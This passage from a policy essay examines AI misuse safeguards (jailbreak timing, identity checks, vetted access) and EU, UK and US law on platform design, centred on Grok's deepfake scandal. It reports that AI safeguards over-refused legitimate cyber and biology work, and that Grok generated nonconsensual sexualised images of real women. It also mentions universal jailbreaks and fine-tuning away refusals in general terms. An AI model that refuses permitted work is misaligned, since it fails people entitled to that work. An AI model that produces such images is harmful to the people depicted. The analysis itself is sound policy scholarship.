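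The estimate is valid only while the safeguards work. Someone may discover and share a universal jailbreak, which works on any request. When Clymer and colleagues simulated this, the risk took three months to pass the limit because people still needed time to complete their attempts. Their hypothetical developer would act in time because it promises to respond within one month, by repairing the safeguards or, if that fails, by restricting access to the model.

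Both periods are only illustrations. If a jailbreak let people do serious harm within days, a month would be far too slow, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open. Grok's pictures could hurt their subjects as soon as they appeared, so a promise to repair the filter within a month would have done little to protect them. The method also needs experts to estimate how many people will attempt misuse and how much damage they would do, and Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The method may be most useful in practice because it makes a developer measure how long evasion takes.

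### Privacy, exclusion and power

Identity checks take away people's anonymity. An outside company, Persona, holds the documents and selfies from Anthropic's checks. Anthropic can view them, for example when it reviews an appeal, and may have to disclose them in response to valid legal process. Customers who use Mythos models must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days by default. Together, these records could tie a named person to everything they asked in the past month. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office has called the concentration of identity data with vendors a systemic concern.

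Anthropic says it uses the documents only to confirm who people are and doesn't train models on them. It also checks only some users, which protects privacy much better than checking everyone. But attackers can keep using unverified accounts for any task that doesn't trigger a check.

The controls also shut out people with good reasons to use the models. Many cyber defenders faced high refusal rates in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In biology, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that Fable models would keep blocking professional queries, which left most biologists and chemists with the less capable Opus models. Anthropic has since reduced false positives in Fable's biology safeguards, and life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2.

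To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI's support staff can't override a rejection or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI removed some approved users after a technical error of its own and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

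OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) defends the general approach, arguing that advanced tools should reach defenders broadly but that "access should scale with trust". This is reasonable, though an established company can prove it is trustworthy much more easily than a talented amateur.

Vetting also gives providers a good deal of power. JPMorganChase was the only major bank on the published list of companies with early access to Mythos Preview. Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* says four rival banks reportedly got access after US officials pressed for it. A bank with earlier access to such a model can find flaws in its own systems sooner. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw cyber access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

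If a model is too dangerous to release openly, someone has to choose who can use it. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built cyber safeguards robust enough for general release. Public criteria, like those Anthropic now has for cyber access, are at least better than a handpicked list. Independent appeals would further limit the company's power.

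### Other services and open-weight models

If one provider turns people away, they can try another. Anthropic expected models with similar cyber abilities to become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. Restricting a model may therefore only delay access to these abilities, but the delay is valuable if defenders use it to fix the flaws they find.

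API measures can't restrict someone who runs an open-weight model at home, and who can also fine-tune away its refusals. Siddiqui and colleagues consider keeping dangerous material out of such a model's training data the most robust approach, although the model may still work some of it out from harmless facts. Society can also prepare for misuse that isn't prevented, for instance by hardening critical infrastructure. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, this lowers either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage when it does, whichever model the attacker uses.

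Siddiqui and colleagues respond to such doubts by arguing that making misuse more expensive is worthwhile even if a well-funded attacker can still manage it, because most attackers have limited resources. For API controls, this argument is convincing only where open-weight models are noticeably worse at the task. If a free model works equally well, attackers can switch to it, and identity checks on the commercial model mostly inconvenience honest customers.

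Refusals avoid many of these drawbacks. They are cheap, don't require proof of identity, and apply to everyone, including people the provider knows nothing about. Vetted access also depends on them, because vetting customers for Daybreak Red would be pointless if the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered the same requests. Adding identity checks and vetting is therefore most justified where specialists need help that would be dangerous to give most other people, or where people can do serious harm by spreading ordinary requests over many accounts.

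## Does the law regulate content rules or product design?

Anthropic and OpenAI adopted identity checks and vetted access largely on their own initiative, and either company could relax them. A law can make such measures compulsory. The European Union and the United Kingdom have laws that regulate product design, but these mostly require companies to assess and reduce risks and let them choose how. The United States has no comparable federal law, so its courts are deciding case by case whether a company is liable for a harmful feed.

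### The EU's duty to assess risk

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs services that carry other people's content. Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these platforms must assess at least once a year any systemic risks "stemming from the design or functioning of their service and its related systems". These risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to children. They must also assess any new feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks before launching it.

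Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. The first example it lists is changing the service's design or features. Outside auditors check compliance every year, and the European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

A platform can break the DSA even if it promptly deletes every illegal post that users report. In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's infinite scroll, saying the feature could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

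The first fine under the DSA also partly concerned design. In late 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in part because its blue checkmarks involved "deceptive design practices". Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X had asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine and that the US Justice Department had applied to support X.

### A chatbot inside a platform

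A separate law, the AI Act, treats AI systems as products. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and, for the most powerful models, to assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026 it has also required labels on deepfakes, though a label would have done little to help a woman when Grok publicly posted a fake image of her undressed.

AI Forensics argued in January 2026 that neither the Digital Services Act (DSA) nor the AI Act fully covered Grok's reply bot. The DSA was designed for platforms that host harmful content supplied by users, but Grok made the pictures itself. The AI Act focuses on how a developer prepares a model rather than on each picture the model produces. The DSA did not cover Grok's own website and app at all, so pressure on X could leave the same capability available there.

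*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X has filed three annual risk reports under the DSA, none of which assessed Grok. AI Forensics found that X acknowledged generative AI as a significant source of risk but did not name its own chatbot. X also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or one of the "related systems" in Article 34, so X should have assessed it. That seems clearly right for the reply bot, which worked only inside X. It is more debatable for Grok's separate website, which people could use without opening X.

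The European Commission opened a formal case on January 26. The case will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026), including whether X submitted a risk assessment before launch (The Paypers, *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*). The case was still open when Vergnolle wrote on December 3, more than ten months later.

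### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The EU also amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. For adults, it covers realistic media that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".

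The EU ban covers tools built to create nudified images, and it also prohibits selling a system without reasonable measures to prevent such images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). Those measures could include abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The ban therefore regulates product design as well as content, and it applies to both Grok's app and its reply bot.

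The ban may still miss many of the pictures that caused the scandal. Much of what researchers counted in January was realistic pictures of women in bikinis, which don't obviously show intimate parts or sexual activity. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until January 8, 2027.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the ban's first day. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent.

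Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist. None rejected the picture for its content, and six produced a nude for free. The test involved no real person's consent, so it can't prove that the sites would have undressed a real person. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process pictures or set up a legal way to test them with donated photographs.

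It is also too soon to judge the law, which has applied for only one day. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but an anonymous website operator may be hard to find. The European Commission is therefore also looking at how people reach these tools. According to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, it asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps from spreading. If the stores and search engines stop listing a tool, fewer people will find it by accident, though anyone who knows the address can still visit it.

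### The UK's duties on systems

The UK's Online Safety Act also requires risk assessments. Its duties on illegal content cover both the content on a service and "the way it is designed, operated and used". Platforms must take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering the most serious illegal content, including intimate image abuse, and must have systems that minimise how long it stays up.

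Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened a case against X on January 12, 2026. On February 3 it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography. As in the EU, the regulator could more easily examine the social network than the company that made the model.

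Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on October 14, reports one concrete change: X fixed a fault investigators had found that sometimes let accounts without verified ages see pornography. The fault had no direct connection to Grok. Ofcom then set aside its questions about X's duties to children, without reaching any findings, to concentrate on illegal content. If it finds a breach, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before it can impose a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

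Ofcom's newest measure against intimate images concerns copies. It gave platforms until September 30 to adopt hash matching or show that something else works equally well, as Ofcom (2026) announced. Hash matching works in three steps:

1. Software calculates a digital fingerprint, called a hash, from an image that someone has reported.
2. The platform calculates a hash for each new upload.
3. If the two are close enough, the platform can block the upload or send it for review.

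This closes a gap, because deleting one copy of an image doesn't stop others from appearing. People who fear that a former partner will publish an intimate photograph can also submit its hash in advance, without handing over the photograph. But the method recognises only images already on the list. Grok made a new picture for each request, so hash matching would have stopped people from reposting the pictures but not stopped Grok from publishing them initially.

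The UK is also introducing a requirement to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report. If intimate images spread as quickly as the Facebook posts that Goldstein and colleagues tracked, many people will see them before the deadline, although removing them still protects the victim from later viewers.

### Jess Asato's case against xAI

A court may be able to order xAI to change Grok even though Ofcom could not investigate the company. Jess Asato, a Labour MP, sued xAI in the High Court in June 2026 over sexualised images that users had made of her. She alleges misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. In July she asked the court to require "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

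Asato's lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible. If the court agrees, it will have regulated a design without any statute about design. An order that protected only Asato could be awkward to follow, since xAI would have to recognise her in any photograph a user uploaded. Blocking such edits for everyone might be simpler.

### Section 230 and design lawsuits in the United States

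Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A person harmed by a Facebook post can therefore sue its author but usually not Facebook. Many plaintiffs now argue that they were harmed by the service's design, for which the company alone is responsible.

In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let the parents of two boys who died in a high-speed crash sue Snap over the design of a Snapchat filter. The filter displayed how fast a user was moving, and the parents said it encouraged reckless driving. The court allowed the suit because Snap could have made the filter safer without changing anything its users posted.

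Feeds are harder to classify because choosing what to show people is a large part of what publishers do, and appeals courts have disagreed about them. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one court held that TikTok's recommendation of a deadly "blackout challenge" to a ten-year-old was the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another court held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the gunman who killed nine people at a church in Charleston.

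The reasoning in *Anderson* could also help platforms. If a recommendation is TikTok's own speech, TikTok can argue that the First Amendment protects it.

In 2023 a federal judge in California ruled feature by feature on claims in a large group of lawsuits about harm to young users. She let claims about features around the feed go ahead, including weak parental controls, poor age checks and obstacles to deleting an account. She found that Section 230 blocked the product defect claims about the feed itself, including its endless content and engagement-driven recommendations.

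In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The judge had earlier rejected the theory that the apps were defective products in the strict legal sense, so the jury considered whether the companies had been careless. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law in a case about child safety. Meta and Google said they would appeal.

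These verdicts make companies pay damages for design choices, but they don't specify which designs would be acceptable. A company might respond with better parental controls, or it might treat the damages as a cost of doing business.

Section 230 probably offers less protection to AI developers. It covers information that someone else provides, but not information the company is partly responsible for creating. Grok's users supplied the requests and often the photographs, but xAI's model made the new pictures. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability case proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a final ruling.

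Congress has also passed a content rule. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

### Building codes for platforms

In their study of Facebook's vaccine policy, Broniatowski and colleagues proposed that platforms follow something like building codes. An architect may design whatever the client wants, provided the building meets safety rules. Companies, governments and researchers would develop design rules for platforms, based on evidence about harm.

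A code of this kind would be much more specific than the DSA. It might limit how many groups can receive a forwarded message, or require a delay before an image tool publishes an edited photograph of a real person. A company would then know whether it had complied, whereas under the DSA's standard of "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures it can't be sure until a regulator or court decides.

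There is still little evidence on which to base such a code. Engineers can test how long a door resists fire, but researchers disagree about whether a chronological feed makes Facebook better or worse. A detailed rule could also lock in a mistake or become obsolete when a company changes its product. Broad duties at least apply to features that legislators did not foresee, such as a chatbot that edits strangers' photographs.

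The drawback of broad duties is that companies assess themselves, so X could omit Grok from its reports. Even when a company identifies a risk, it may do little about it. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. The risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Still, the reports gave the Commission a basis for holding Meta accountable. The Commission now wants Meta to consider verifying its advertisers' identities, which would be a change of architecture.

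Design duties can also threaten lawful speech. A platform that must reduce a vaguely defined risk may suppress anything that could contribute to it. If the law had required Facebook to reduce vaccine hesitancy, for example, the company would have had a strong reason to suppress the *Chicago Tribune*'s accurate story about the doctor who died. Rules that apply regardless of subject, such as forwarding limits, largely avoid this problem, though they also slow useful messages.

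Design and content are also hard to separate in American lawsuits. An endless feed would hardly addict anyone if nobody wanted to watch the videos, so a claim about the feed is partly a claim about the videos. The claim in *Lemmon* was stronger because the speed filter was dangerous whatever a user wrote in the message.

### Have these laws reduced harm?

Design rules have not yet been shown to reduce harm in any of these legal systems. The Grok episode shows why this is hard to establish. The table combines AI Forensics' timeline of official actions with the changes X made in January 2026.

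| Date | Official action | Change by X |
|---|---|---|
| January 2 | French authorities open an investigation | – |
| January 8–9 | The Commission orders X to keep its records on Grok | X limits the reply bot's images to paying users |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens its case; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok by this date | – |
| January 14–15 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing |
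| January 26 | The Commission opens its formal case | – |

X made its main changes within two weeks of the first investigation, before any regulator had ruled against it. The threat of fines may have hurried the company, but so may the public outrage, and the dates alone don't show how much each contributed. A slow case can therefore still have quick effects, but a fine years later would not prove that the law had protected anyone in January.

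So far, regulators have mostly measured what companies do. X met targets it had agreed with Ofcom for reviewing reports of illegal hate and terrorist content faster, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), but Ofcom remained concerned about how X handled such material. Review speed doesn't show how many people saw a post before it was reviewed. Ofcom plans to publish a report in summer 2027 on the industry's progress in reducing online harms to women and girls, which could provide better evidence if it measures exposure before and after the new rules.
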